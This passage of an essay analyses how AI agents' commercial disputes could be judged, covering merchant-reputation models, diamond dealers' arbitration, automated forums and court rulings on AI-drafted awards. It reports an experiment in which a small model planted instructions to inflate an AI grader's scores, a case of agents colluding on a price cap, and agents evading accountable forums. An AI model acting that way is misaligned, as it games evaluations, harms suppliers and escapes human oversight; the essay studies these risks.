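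(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)].

The award therefore has to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that a cheat would rather pay it than leave. Say an honest trade earns each side $100, a cheat takes $400, a query costs $5, an appeal costs $50, and paying an award costs exactly its amount. The award must be at least $300, the extra gain from cheating. If δ is 0.9, future trade is worth 95 × 9 = $855, so any award from $300 to $855 works. If δ is 0.7, future trade is worth only about $222, so no award works.

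When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for an appeal or an award, and the only running cost is the $5 query. Merchants keep paying for it because, under the rule in step 3, a merchant who skips the query cannot appeal. Each merchant checks records to protect himself, and together these checks deter cheating.

### When the judge wants a bribe

Milgrom and colleagues then drop the assumption that the judge is honest. Suppose he threatens to report a false unpaid award unless a merchant with a clean record pays him. In their equilibrium, merchants expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time, at a price that takes all the profit. Paying therefore makes sense only for a merchant who plans to cheat one last partner and disappear. A merchant who refuses loses one trade and keeps his future. He will refuse any demand if

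(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ α − *Q*.

The judge loses a query fee whenever a merchant refuses, so he has no reason to ask. In the dollar example, future trade must now be worth at least $395 instead of $300, which raises the lowest workable δ from about 0.76 to 0.81. The paper's three sets of sample values are right at the limit of the original test and all fail this stricter one, but they would pass both with a somewhat higher δ.

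A cheat could also bribe the judge to hide an unpaid award from the next partner, then cheat that partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the most difficult kind of bribery to deter, and they did not solve it. It is also the kind most like forum selling, since the forum profits by serving the side that cheats.

The model also has only one judge, so it can't show that merchants choosing among several judges would end up with an honest one. Milgrom and colleagues give a reason to expect a single dominant forum. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and keep his right to trade at Champagne, so a record deters cheating better when it covers more trade. But if the dominant forum becomes corrupt, honest merchants have nowhere else to go.

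### Copies and new names

AI agents meet several of the model's assumptions better than merchants did. A query can cost a fraction of a cent. If the forum lets it file, an agent can also complain about a $4 purchase that no person would bother to dispute. In Milgrom and colleagues' sample values, half of any assets transferred to pay an award are lost, whereas a digital payment loses very little. An agent that trades every few minutes also has a δ close to 1.

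The assumption of a lasting identity is a bigger problem. In the model, an unpaid award stays on the cheat's record forever. If a cheat can get a new name with a clean record, refusing to pay costs only the price of the name. With the numbers above, an award must be at least $300 to deter cheating, so a new name must also cost at least $300.

Copying creates a separate problem, even for agents that keep their names. Milgrom and colleagues assume that a merchant makes one trade at a time and that the judge updates the record before the next one. But a seller with $855 of future trade to lose could send out three copies of its agent at once, all with the same clean record. Honest trading would earn $300 and preserve the $855, for a total of $1,155. Cheating all three partners would bring in $1,200, so the seller does better by cheating and vanishing. A forum could prevent this by limiting how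 many open trades one record can support, or by requiring a deposit for each.

A deposit also discourages traders from taking a new name to escape a bad record, because a trader who disappears loses the $300 left with the forum. Another remedy is to attach the record to the agent's principal, who is usually bound by the agent's contracts anyway. The penalty has to reach the principal because a program has no income of its own to protect. But a principal can be a company, and in many places registering a new company with a clean record costs less than $300.

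Shahidi and colleagues discuss several ways to tie agents to people. Platforms can require a login, but a person whom one platform bans can often open another account. A second identity is harder to get if the platform requires a government digital identity or an iris scan that confirms each account belongs to a different human. Stronger identification also has a drawback, because anonymity is sometimes useful in bargaining. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices.

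Agents might also be able to do without reputation in some cases. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs that can read each other's source code cooperate even in a single trade, because each can check that the other will cooperate in return. For that to work in a real market, a buyer's agent would need proof that the code it reads is the code the seller is actually running. (Experiments covered later test how AI agents respond to reputation.)

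### Why diamond dealers obeyed their own arbitrators

New York's Diamond Dealers Club made it hard for a cheat to come back under another name, because joining was slow and expensive. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes how the club, which had 2,000 members, admitted new ones. An applicant needed two years in the industry. The club posted his photograph for ten days so that members could object, charged him $5,000 and put him on probation for two more years.

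Members agreed in advance to take their disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, and the club fined or expelled those who went to court instead. The club received about 150 complaints a year, and an estimated 85% settled in compulsory conciliation. The arbitrators were fellow members, elected for two-year terms. They had to rule within ten days of a hearing and gave no reasons. They could order remedies other than compensation. When one dealer wrongly accused another of stealing a stone, they ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity. A loser could appeal to five other arbitrators if he paid three times the original fee and put up security for the award.

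If the loser paid promptly, the club officially kept the case secret. If he had not paid after ten working days, it posted the decision with his photograph and informed the other diamond exchanges, or bourses. The world federation had twenty bourses, and each had agreed to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed. Publicizing nonpayment in this way is very close to the model's record of unpaid awards. The club could also suspend or expel the loser, and it preferred suspension because an expelled dealer has little to lose by suing.

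Members had strong reasons to stay. They handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. A New York court could take three years to decide a case and would probably not compensate a dealer for the deals he missed while his money was tied up. Dealers also sold to each other on credit, so a dealer with a bad reputation lost financing as well as customers. Many were Orthodox Jews, and if one refused to pay, a rabbinical court could exclude him from community life. The legal scholar Barak Richman adds that dealers stayed honest even in their last deals because they wanted their children to inherit the business. In the model's terms, that kept δ high for a dealer about to retire. A firm about to shut down its AI agent may have no similar reason to stay honest.

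Bernstein concluded that a private system like this survives only if its members do better under it than under the ordinary law. The club's expulsion of Martin Rapaport in the early 1980s supports her. The official reason was that he had insulted the industry in the press, but the real reason was that members disliked the price list he published. He had not broken any contracts, so other dealers learned nothing they needed to know from the expulsion, and the club could not drive him out of the trade. It later readmitted him, and he became one of its arbitrators.

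The diamond trade also had unusual advantages. The De Beers cartel controlled 80–85% of the world's rough diamonds and pressed new trading centres to set up bourses with their own arbitration. De Beers has since begun selling directly to consumers, one of several pressures on the old network that Richman describes in *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation*. But the American cotton industry almost entirely left the public courts too, as Bernstein reports in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001).

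Dealers obeyed the club because they needed to stay in it. This complicates the competition argument, since a forum has less reason to judge well when its users need to stay. Free choice works best if honest traders can easily leave a bad forum and cheats' records follow them to the next one. The bourses came fairly close, because a member of one could trade at all twenty, and any awards he hadn't paid followed him. Bourses also competed for foreign dealers, who cared whether a bourse's members were trustworthy. AI agents would need something similar, such as a record that many forums share, and each forum would then have to trust the others' rulings.

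### Did the Champagne fairs have private judges?

The historical example behind the model is in dispute. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reexamined the evidence and concluded that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1220s held court throughout each fair. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal to higher courts, as a Genoese merchant did in Paris in 1306. Edwards and Ogilvie also found no sign that the courts applied a separate code written by merchants.

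Ogilvie and Carus (2014) extend the objection, arguing that economic history does not support the idea that private institutions successfully stood in for missing public ones. By contrast, Leeson and Smith (2011) argue in *The Law Merchant and International Trade* that international trade first took off under merchants' own courts.

Edwards and Ogilvie have the better evidence on the Champagne fairs. The best reply is to give up the claim that merchants managed without the state and defend the mechanism. Milgrom and colleagues said that the judge might be a local official and that the local lord could appoint honest judges. The count's power to seize goods also ended at his borders, and London's authorities put off the fair wardens' demands from 1293 to 1300. The wardens later banned merchants from any jurisdiction that had failed to make a debtor pay, but there is no evidence that they used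 this sanction to enforce ordinary contracts before about 1260. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants who had gone home still paid because they could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, and the trade there was too profitable to give up. This explanation matches the model's third condition, except that the judge is public rather than private.

Their account also gives some of the best evidence that competition between forums can work. At Provins, one of the fair towns, a charter of 1252 let foreign merchants take cases to the mayor's court instead of the count's. Court fees were the towns' only regular income, so the mayors wanted the business. A local priory ran a third court during the first week of the autumn fair. It was known for quick rulings and low fees, and it customarily sat until midnight on its last day to get through its cases. Edwards and Ogilvie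 think this rivalry encouraged the courts to be impartial.

But these were all public courts, and the count taxed the fairs, so he profited when both buyers and sellers came back. A panel that depends on sellers to name it has no such interest in whether buyers return. The count's successors did not always share his interest. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods for the king's benefit. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99, and to 1,760 by about 1310. Merchants left, as the competition argument would lead us to expect, but the crown continued the policies that had driven them away.

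## The case that free choice weakens human accountability

The threat of leaving, as merchants left the Champagne fairs, protects only people who can choose a forum. The people whose stolen addresses were in the database of the worked example never chose one. A more pessimistic view of AI agents starts with people in their position. It has five premises:

1. Human review of a dispute costs money and time.
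2. The contracting parties bear that cost, while outsiders and the public get much of the benefit.
3. People judge AI agents largely on price and speed, so the agents they keep will favour forums without human review.
4. Forums that keep human review will lose business, so forums will compete to drop it.
5. As fewer cases reach people, fewer people learn to judge them, and human review gets slower, worse and more expensive.

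If all five hold, fewer and fewer disputes will reach a person who is accountable for the result, even though nobody intended this.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run them. A government that depends on human officials, for example, has to worry that some will refuse an order. As AI takes over the work, people's influence over these systems weakens. The researchers expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. In law, they worry that rules could become too complex for people to use without AI.

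### Why the parties buy too little review

Suppose a forum can have a person read each file before it releases the money. With made-up numbers, reading costs the two parties $20 a case and saves them $5 on average by catching mistakes. One file in 100 also reveals a fraud that would have cost outsiders $5,000, so reading saves outsiders an average of $50 a case. The total saving is $55 for $20, but the parties would be paying $20 to save only $5, so they pick a forum where nobody reads the file.

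More generally, suppose review costs *c* and is worth *b* to the parties and *s* to everyone else. The parties skip it whenever *b* < *c*, but it is worth having whenever *b* + *s* > *c*. The pessimistic argument is about the cases where both are true, *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) predicts a similar gap in the systems that agents rely on. Private firms have good reason to build communication protocols, which make agents more useful, but may provide too few tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) finds a similar problem within a single sale. Sellers provide too little proof that their pricing agents followed the rules, because buyers, who then have less to inspect, get some of the benefit. However, sellers can also provide too much proof if it helps them charge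 more.

### How well the premises hold up

All five premises are at least partly empirical. The premise about the cost of human review is the easiest to support. In the ADRP draft, for example, the minimum filing fee is far higher for human arbitrators than for an AI panel. Human review must sometimes benefit outsiders, since a judge who reads a file can notice a crime, but the size of that benefit is unknown.

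The claim about price and speed is much less certain. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that deployed agents already negotiate supplier contracts at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Agents therefore have the opportunity to influence forum clauses, but the report does not show which forums they prefer. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, says that safety-conscious agents lose out because they cost more and take longer. Ruan's employer, the NetX Foundation, promotes a blockchain and token as the remedy, so this claim needs support from a source with less stake in that remedy.

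Selection also doesn't affect every model in the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents played a repeated game that set each agent's gain against the group's, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude models kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. The agents were simulated and ran on models that are now old. Still, if the same pressure can produce such different results, a drift towards the cheapest forum isn't inevitable.

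The best evidence on whether forums compete to please those who pick them comes from human litigants, and a later section covers it under forum selling. A hypothetical example can illustrate the decay of human skill, which is harder to measure. A panel with a monthly payroll of $100,000 that hears 5,000 cases a month would need to charge $20 per case to cover it. If 4,000 of those cases go to an automated rival, the panel must either charge $100 for each remaining case, which drives more cases away, or lay off experienced people.

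Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, give a reason why nobody might notice. When agents with many different owners plan a job, carry it out and evaluate the result, no outsider sees the whole process. They call this the "Logic Monopoly". They measure what a person can inspect as the share of connections between software services that are visible to that person. If a job involves 40 connections and a firm can see only the 10 in its own systems, its inspectability is 0.25. Trying harder won't help, because the other 30 are inside other companies. If one of those companies also runs the AI evaluator, the firm can't see how it reached its ruling either. (Their remedy leaves the judging to humans.)

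Ruan and Zhang's claim is a convincing description of what could happen, but much of the evidence they cite comes from simulations, and both work for the NetX Foundation. Hammond and colleagues add that responsibility can become diffuse when several AI systems contribute to a decision, much as bystanders at an accident each assume that somebody else will help.

### Drift and evasion

Free choice of forum can weaken human accountability even if no agent wants to escape human control. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence without any AI system scheming or grabbing power, even while each system follows its instructions. In drift, parties move disputes out of accountable forums because other forums are cheaper or faster. In evasion, an agent or its principal picks a forum because people can't hold anyone to account there, as some shipowners pick lax registries.

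Offering agents a human-reviewed forum at the same price and speed as the automated one could show whether they were drifting away from human review or evading it. Agents that had only drifted would have no reason to avoid the human-reviewed forum, while evasive agents would still avoid it and might even pay to do so. A subsidy that covered the cost of human review would therefore stop drift but not evasion.

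Selection can also produce behaviour that is hard to distinguish from evasion. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on texts mentioning that planted instructions can trick AI systems. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible on a grader's scale of 0 to 10. The model planted an instruction and got a score of 1,000 about 4% of the time when told that another AI would grade the reviews, but it never tried this when told that humans would. Attempts quickly became more common when the researchers trained it further, using the AI grader's scores as the reward.

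Nobody had told the model to cheat. Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, so the 4% figure matters less than the increase under training. An AI forum could likewise lead the agents that appear before it to cheat without being told to. If an agent happens to win cases by manipulating the judge, its principal may see only a good record and keep using it.

### Three buyers and a price ceiling

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that seeks the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers.

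Three rival furniture makers each buy 1,000 sheets of plywood a month from the same supplier at $100 a sheet. Their AI agents agree to pay no more than $90. Each firm saves $10,000 a month and, if sales stay the same, the supplier loses $30,000. But each agent has a reason to break the agreement. When plywood is scarce, an agent that secretly offers $92 can keep its firm's factory running while the rivals' factories stand idle. Suppose that is worth $15,000 to the firm, after paying the higher price.

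If one agent does this, the other two firms can't successfully sue. A court would refuse to enforce the price ceiling because British and EU competition law make such agreements void. This makes the cartel fragile, which is good for the supplier.

Now suppose each agent has left a deposit with a private forum that can check everyone's invoices. If the forum detects a violation with probability *p* and confiscates a deposit of *D*, breaking the agreement costs *pD* on average. With *p* = 0.8, a deposit of $18,750 cancels the $15,000 gain. The forum can enforce the ceiling without a court because it already has the money.

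An accurate, cheap forum like the one that kept the seller honest in the database example can therefore also help rivals collude. All three agents choose the forum together, knowing exactly what it does, but their choice doesn't protect the supplier, who may never learn that the forum exists, let alone that it punishes agents for offering more than $90.

Algorithms may be able to coordinate even without such a forum. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. This evidence comes from deployed software, but the software set prices for sellers and was much simpler than today's agents.

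Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied whether agents would make deals that nobody had suggested to them. In their simulations, six agents competed for a limited supply of paid tasks and could elect a leader. In the six runs where the leader assigned the tasks, agents made ten promises of access to work and traded votes for access three times. In the six runs where the leader had no such power, they did neither. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents bargain more when somebody has the power to deliver what is promised, as a forum that holds deposits would.

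### What competition law says about the principals

Competition law holds the furniture makers responsible for what their agents do. According to the law firm Bristows, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said in March 2026 that a business is responsible for an AI agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) takes the same position on consumer law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* notes that the CMA also sees a risk that agents will collude without any agreement between the humans behind them. The furniture makers would therefore be unwise to rely on the defence that they only asked for a low price. In the United States, price-fixing is illegal for buyers as well as sellers, and it can be a crime. PYMNTS points out that the firms could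 also have a separate dispute with their AI suppliers over who should have prevented the agreement.

The line between sharing information and fixing prices is less clear. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that software that collects competitors' prices and sends back aggregated figures is exchanging information, which is often lawful. A service that reported the average price of plywood might qualify. But a forum that confiscates a deposit because an agent paid $92 is enforcing the price.

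The forum's operator could also face legal liability. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* warns that a platform involved in passing hidden instructions between competitors' agents could create an unlawful "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which rivals coordinate through a common intermediary. A forum that held the deposits would be an obvious hub. In the United States, FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* advises firms with purchasing agents to model their compliance on the settlement involving RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. It adds that California now treats the coercive use of common pricing algorithms as automatically unlawful.

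These rules work only if somebody discovers the agreement. The supplier sees three firms offering $90, which might just be the going rate. Even after discovery, the OECD warns, the lack of direct human control makes it harder to attribute harm under laws that depend on intent or direct causation. It suggests that liability may have to shift towards responsibility for design and oversight. The deposits could help investigators if the cartel used a smart contract on a public blockchain, because anyone who found the contract could read the rule against paying more than $90.

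### Would anyone pay for human review?

Principals have their own reasons to want a person in charge. Suppose a firm's agent orders 10,000 brackets instead of 1,000. An automated evaluator that only compares the delivery with the order will approve the payment, so the firm will want a person who can consider whether the order was a mistake. If such errors cost $20,000 each and happen once in 1,000 orders, and human review can recover half the loss, then review is worth $10 an order to the firm. A reviewer paid to look for the firm's mistakes may also notice stolen addresses, which gives outsiders some protection.

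This is a serious problem for the pessimistic argument, because human review could survive on private demand wherever orders are large. Private demand doesn't help much with the $4 job, or with the plywood cartel, where nobody who pays for the forum wants an independent person to read the file.

Insurers and lenders might insist on human recourse even when principals don't. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistake will want to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which requires a named defendant and a forum that will hear the claim. A lender won't want a program to empty a borrower's account on a ruling that nobody can appeal. Either could set conditions for all of a firm's contracts at once, including those too small for the firm to think about. This prediction is based on their incentives, not on evidence of what they now require of firms that use AI agents. Insurers and lenders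 would also mainly protect their own money. The furniture makers' insurer has no stake in the supplier's lost $30,000 unless its policy covers competition claims.

Another objection is that human forums aren't always accountable themselves. The diamond dealers' arbitrators gave no reasons, while some automated forums keep a permanent log of every step, which makes errors easier to find and prove. But DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, from a group of British regulators, warns that users may struggle to contest an opaque agent's decision, such as the denial of a refund. A perfect record of five AI validators voting "no" doesn't show why they did so or whom the loser can ask for another hearing. An automated forum with good records and a human appeal could easily be more accountable than the diamond dealers' forum, so automated rulings don't always reduce accountability.

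A forum could also have people check a random sample of its rulings. If a check costs $150 and the forum checks one case in 50, that adds only $3 a case. Random checks could also reach disputes that neither side would appeal because both would rather avoid attention. Competition could still push forums to drop the $3 charge, unless a law required all of them to charge it.

Whether such laws would arrive in time is a political question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. Drift between forums would likewise have to continue through scandals, lawsuits and elections. Legislators have intervened before, for example by giving American credit-card holders the right to dispute billing errors. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies that profit from automation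 can use their money to influence the law. They propose tracking the loss of human influence with measures such as how much AI systems spend without supervision. Forums could similarly publish the share of rulings that a person has read and the share that the losing side contests, which would show whether drift was happening early enough to respond.

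## The case for keeping human courts and arbitrators in charge

Anyone who loses money through an AI agent can sue today, and a judge will have to decide the case under existing law, even before legislators notice any drift away from human forums. People who want to keep human forums in charge build their argument on this. They can accept that software will handle most routine complaints, as long as a court or a human arbitrator has the last word and can find out what the agents did.

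Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court, and the law professor David Hoffman make a similar argument in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026). According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they think the market is unlikely to supply the missing legal foundations on its own. They expect courts and regulators to settle the disputes anyway, using doctrines not designed for autonomous software, and the results to be costly, fragmented and hard to predict. They therefore urge the companies building these systems to help shape the foundations first.

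McCormack was president and chief executive of the American Arbitration Association when the paper appeared in April 2026. The association later announced that its chief executive would step down on 2 October, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. An organisation that sells arbitration benefits when companies fear litigation, so her forecast of expensive and unpredictable courts also promotes the association's business. Her claim that courts will decide these disputes whether or not the industry prepares is easier to check, and the evidence so far supports it.

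### Why the market leaves gaps

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told customers that they could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. When a passenger took the case to a tribunal, Air Canada blamed the chatbot and argued that it was legally distinct from the company. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, as Gilbert + Tobin describe, and made the airline pay under existing law.

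It can be hard for an agent to prove what a seller's website showed it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that tries to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but leaves out tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. If it books and the bill is too high, the only record of what the page displayed is the agent's own. The resort could keep a record too, but that costs money and might help the guest win a dispute.

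Sellers do have some reason to keep records. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, advises merchants and payment companies to store proof of what a customer reviewed and authorised, because it will help them defend against claims. Companies will probably keep evidence that protects them more readily than evidence that protects the other side.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the credit cards, insurance and security practices of ordinary online commerce are likely to handle contract and liability problems better than broad design principles would. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) expects existing law to cover most of the risks, with courts setting precedents as they go. Both approaches still depend on courts, which enforce the law behind card disputes and insurance claims.

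The old methods could work less well at scale, though. McCormack and Hoffman discussed class actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog that interviewed them. The blog also mentions payments that nobody can reverse, such as some stablecoin transfers. A court that rules against a seller paid that way has to find the seller before it can recover the money.

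### Finding someone to sue

A court can rule only against a party it can identify, and Hadfield and Koh point out that states had to invent legal identity. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the 4th century BCE to make people easier to tax. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to enforce a contract in court. Companies today register so that they can sue and be sued, but AI agents have no equivalent register.

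Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to assign legal responsibility for what AI agents do. A state could require a person or company to register each contracting agent and answer for everything it does. Or it could let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation. Each agent would then need assets that a court could seize, because otherwise someone who won a case against it could not collect.

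*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops the technical side of the first option, which it calls identity binding. A service authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to a particular agent or action, much as a licence plate and a registry link a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when someone needs to bring a claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But intermediaries can leak data, and people such as whistleblowers sometimes need anonymity, so Chan and colleagues don't recommend binding for every use. They also propose tools for undoing an agent's actions, which would help when a ruling comes after the agent has acted.

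Identifying the principal doesn't settle how much the principal owes. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee very little of what it will do. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that applying agency law naively could make this worse. If liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how closely the principal controls it, a firm can reduce its liability by supervising less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, and the answer will often include the developer.

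Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of disciplining human agents will work on software. Bonuses and fines have no effect on a program that isn't programmed to seek money, and programming it to seek money for itself would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many AI failures also come from incompetence, which incentives can't fix. Supervision is difficult too, because people would have to check systems they adopted for outperforming people. Kolt concludes that human oversight isn't enough by itself, and that AI monitors could help but would share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor.

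*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a smart contract should act as the judge because agents cannot be sued or made to testify. For example, when one agent pays another for a computation, the program releases the money once it receives cryptographic proof that the work is complete. That would work well for computations that software can verify. It wouldn't help with the database job if the seller had merged two people named John Smith, because no cryptographic proof exists that such work was done correctly. And anyone who can identify an agent's principal can sue the principal instead.

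### Setting aside an award

Courts have the most power over private forums when a winner needs help collecting or a loser asks a judge to annul the award. Under the New York Convention, a court can refuse to enforce a foreign award that conflicts with its country's public policy or concerns a matter that the country's law doesn't allow arbitrators to decide.

In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. A medical clinic had claimed C$1,225,000 from a health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it was filed too late. Every legal source he cited was fictitious. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't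 check.

The judge, Martin Sheehan, annulled the award because he found that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his decision. He held that an AI tool may assist as a law clerk would, but the reasoning has to remain the arbitrator's. Minor use of AI might not have mattered. He rejected the argument that the award violated public policy, because a legal error isn't a ground for annulment in Quebec. The parties had 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator.

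The parties' consent can change whether a court upholds an award that someone other than the arbitrator drafted. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award in 1999 as a young assistant to a South African arbitrator. The losing company objected when it found out, but the appeal court upheld the award because the parties had agreed that Milo would do substantive work under the arbitrator's direction. Two firms that knowingly accept AI drafting could expect a similar ruling.

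It is less clear whether they could remove the human entirely. Mayer Brown notes that under French law only a natural person can be an arbitrator. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which could support the use of an all-AI panel that both sides chose. But the legal scholar Amy Schmitz, in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

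The first American case to raise the issue, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, ended without resolving it. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against the game company Valve and asked a federal court in California to throw out the award because, he said, the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the winter holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and had wanted to finish before a trip.

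The award also contained claims that nobody had put in evidence, such as that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. LaPaglia's other evidence was weaker. His lawyer's clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph looked AI-written, and ChatGPT said it did. Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that AI had made up. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes both sides.

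The judge dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it mattered. *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (LexisNexis, 2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts power to hear these challenges. LaPaglia's also involved less than the $75,000 required for a federal court to hear a dispute between citizens of different states. Someone challenging an award over a $400 database job would have the same problem. They could still go to state court, but a lawyer would cost more than the job.

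Even a stronger challenge to an award might fail. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg that he doubts a made-up citation alone would overturn an American award. More cases may soon test this, since Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that experts link AI to a rise in challenges to awards.

### Rules that a contract cannot remove

Some laws, which lawyers call mandatory rules, apply whatever the parties choose. Competition law is an example. In *Eco Swiss* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that a national court that annuls awards on public-policy grounds must also annul awards that break EU competition law. The furniture makers in the plywood example therefore couldn't rely on a European court to uphold an award enforcing their price ceiling, though the forum in that example didn't need a court's help.

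Other rules protect the weaker party's choice of court. In the European Union, a consumer can usually sue in her own country's courts if the trader targets that country, and she keeps that right even if she accepted a clause to the contrary before the dispute. Employees have similar protection. An AI agent that accepts a seller's forum clause when making a purchase can't give up these rights for its principal either.

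American law gives people less protection. Courts enforce most arbitration clauses in consumer and employment contracts. The Federal Arbitration Act exempts many transport workers, and since 2022 people who allege sexual harassment or assault have been able to go to court even if they had already signed an arbitration clause. States have limited room to add exceptions. In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton warns that federal law might override a complete state ban on AI in arbitration. The AAA expects to extend its AI Arbitrator eventually to consumer and employment cases.

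The EU's AI Act regulates the judging software itself. It classes as high-risk any AI meant to help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. A non-binding recital limits the alternative dispute resolution category to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. Suppliers of high-risk systems must keep technical records, build in logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act doesn't ban courts or other dispute forums from using AI, although the same recital states that final decisions in court must remain human-driven.

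These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, led to their postponement until 2 December 2027 for this category. Data protection law already gives individuals, but not companies, a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that affect them legally.

It is also unclear which of the new forums the Act covers. An AI panel that issues awards probably counts as dispute resolution, but the supplier of an AI evaluator that releases escrow money could call it quality control. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act also doesn't define an "agent". They conclude that a high-risk agentic system whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's requirements. That would rule out an AI judge whose standards shifted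 in ways nobody could trace.

### Paying for the human

The most obvious objection to human courts and arbitrators is that they cost too much for purchases like the $4 job. The usual reply is tiered review, in which software makes the first ruling and people hear appeals in larger cases and check a random sample of the rest.

Suppose an appeal to a human costs $150, and the appellant gets the fee back if she wins. If *V* is the amount at stake and *r* is her chance of winning, appealing is worthwhile when

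*rV* > 150(1 − *r*), that is, when *r* > 150/(*V* + 150).

For the $400 job, she should appeal if her chance of winning is better than about 27%. For the $4 job, she would need about 97%, so almost nobody would appeal. For a $50,000 order, even a 1% chance would be enough. The fee should therefore rise with the amount at stake, or people will spend their time on hopeless appeals.

Random checks can cover the small cases, and they cost less per case as a forum grows. If reviewers check 400 rulings and agree with 80% of them, the rate for all the forum's rulings is probably within four percentage points of that, however many there are. At $150 each, the checks cost $60,000. For a forum with four million disputes, that is 1.5 cents a case, which is affordable even when the dispute is over a $4 purchase, but for one with 4,000 disputes it is $15. Sampling therefore suits large forums, and a rule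 requiring it could push small ones out of business.

A sample also misses rare problems. If a seller has found a trick that fools the AI in one case in 10,000, a check of 400 rulings has only about a 4% chance of including an example, and the check does nothing for the buyers who lost those cases.

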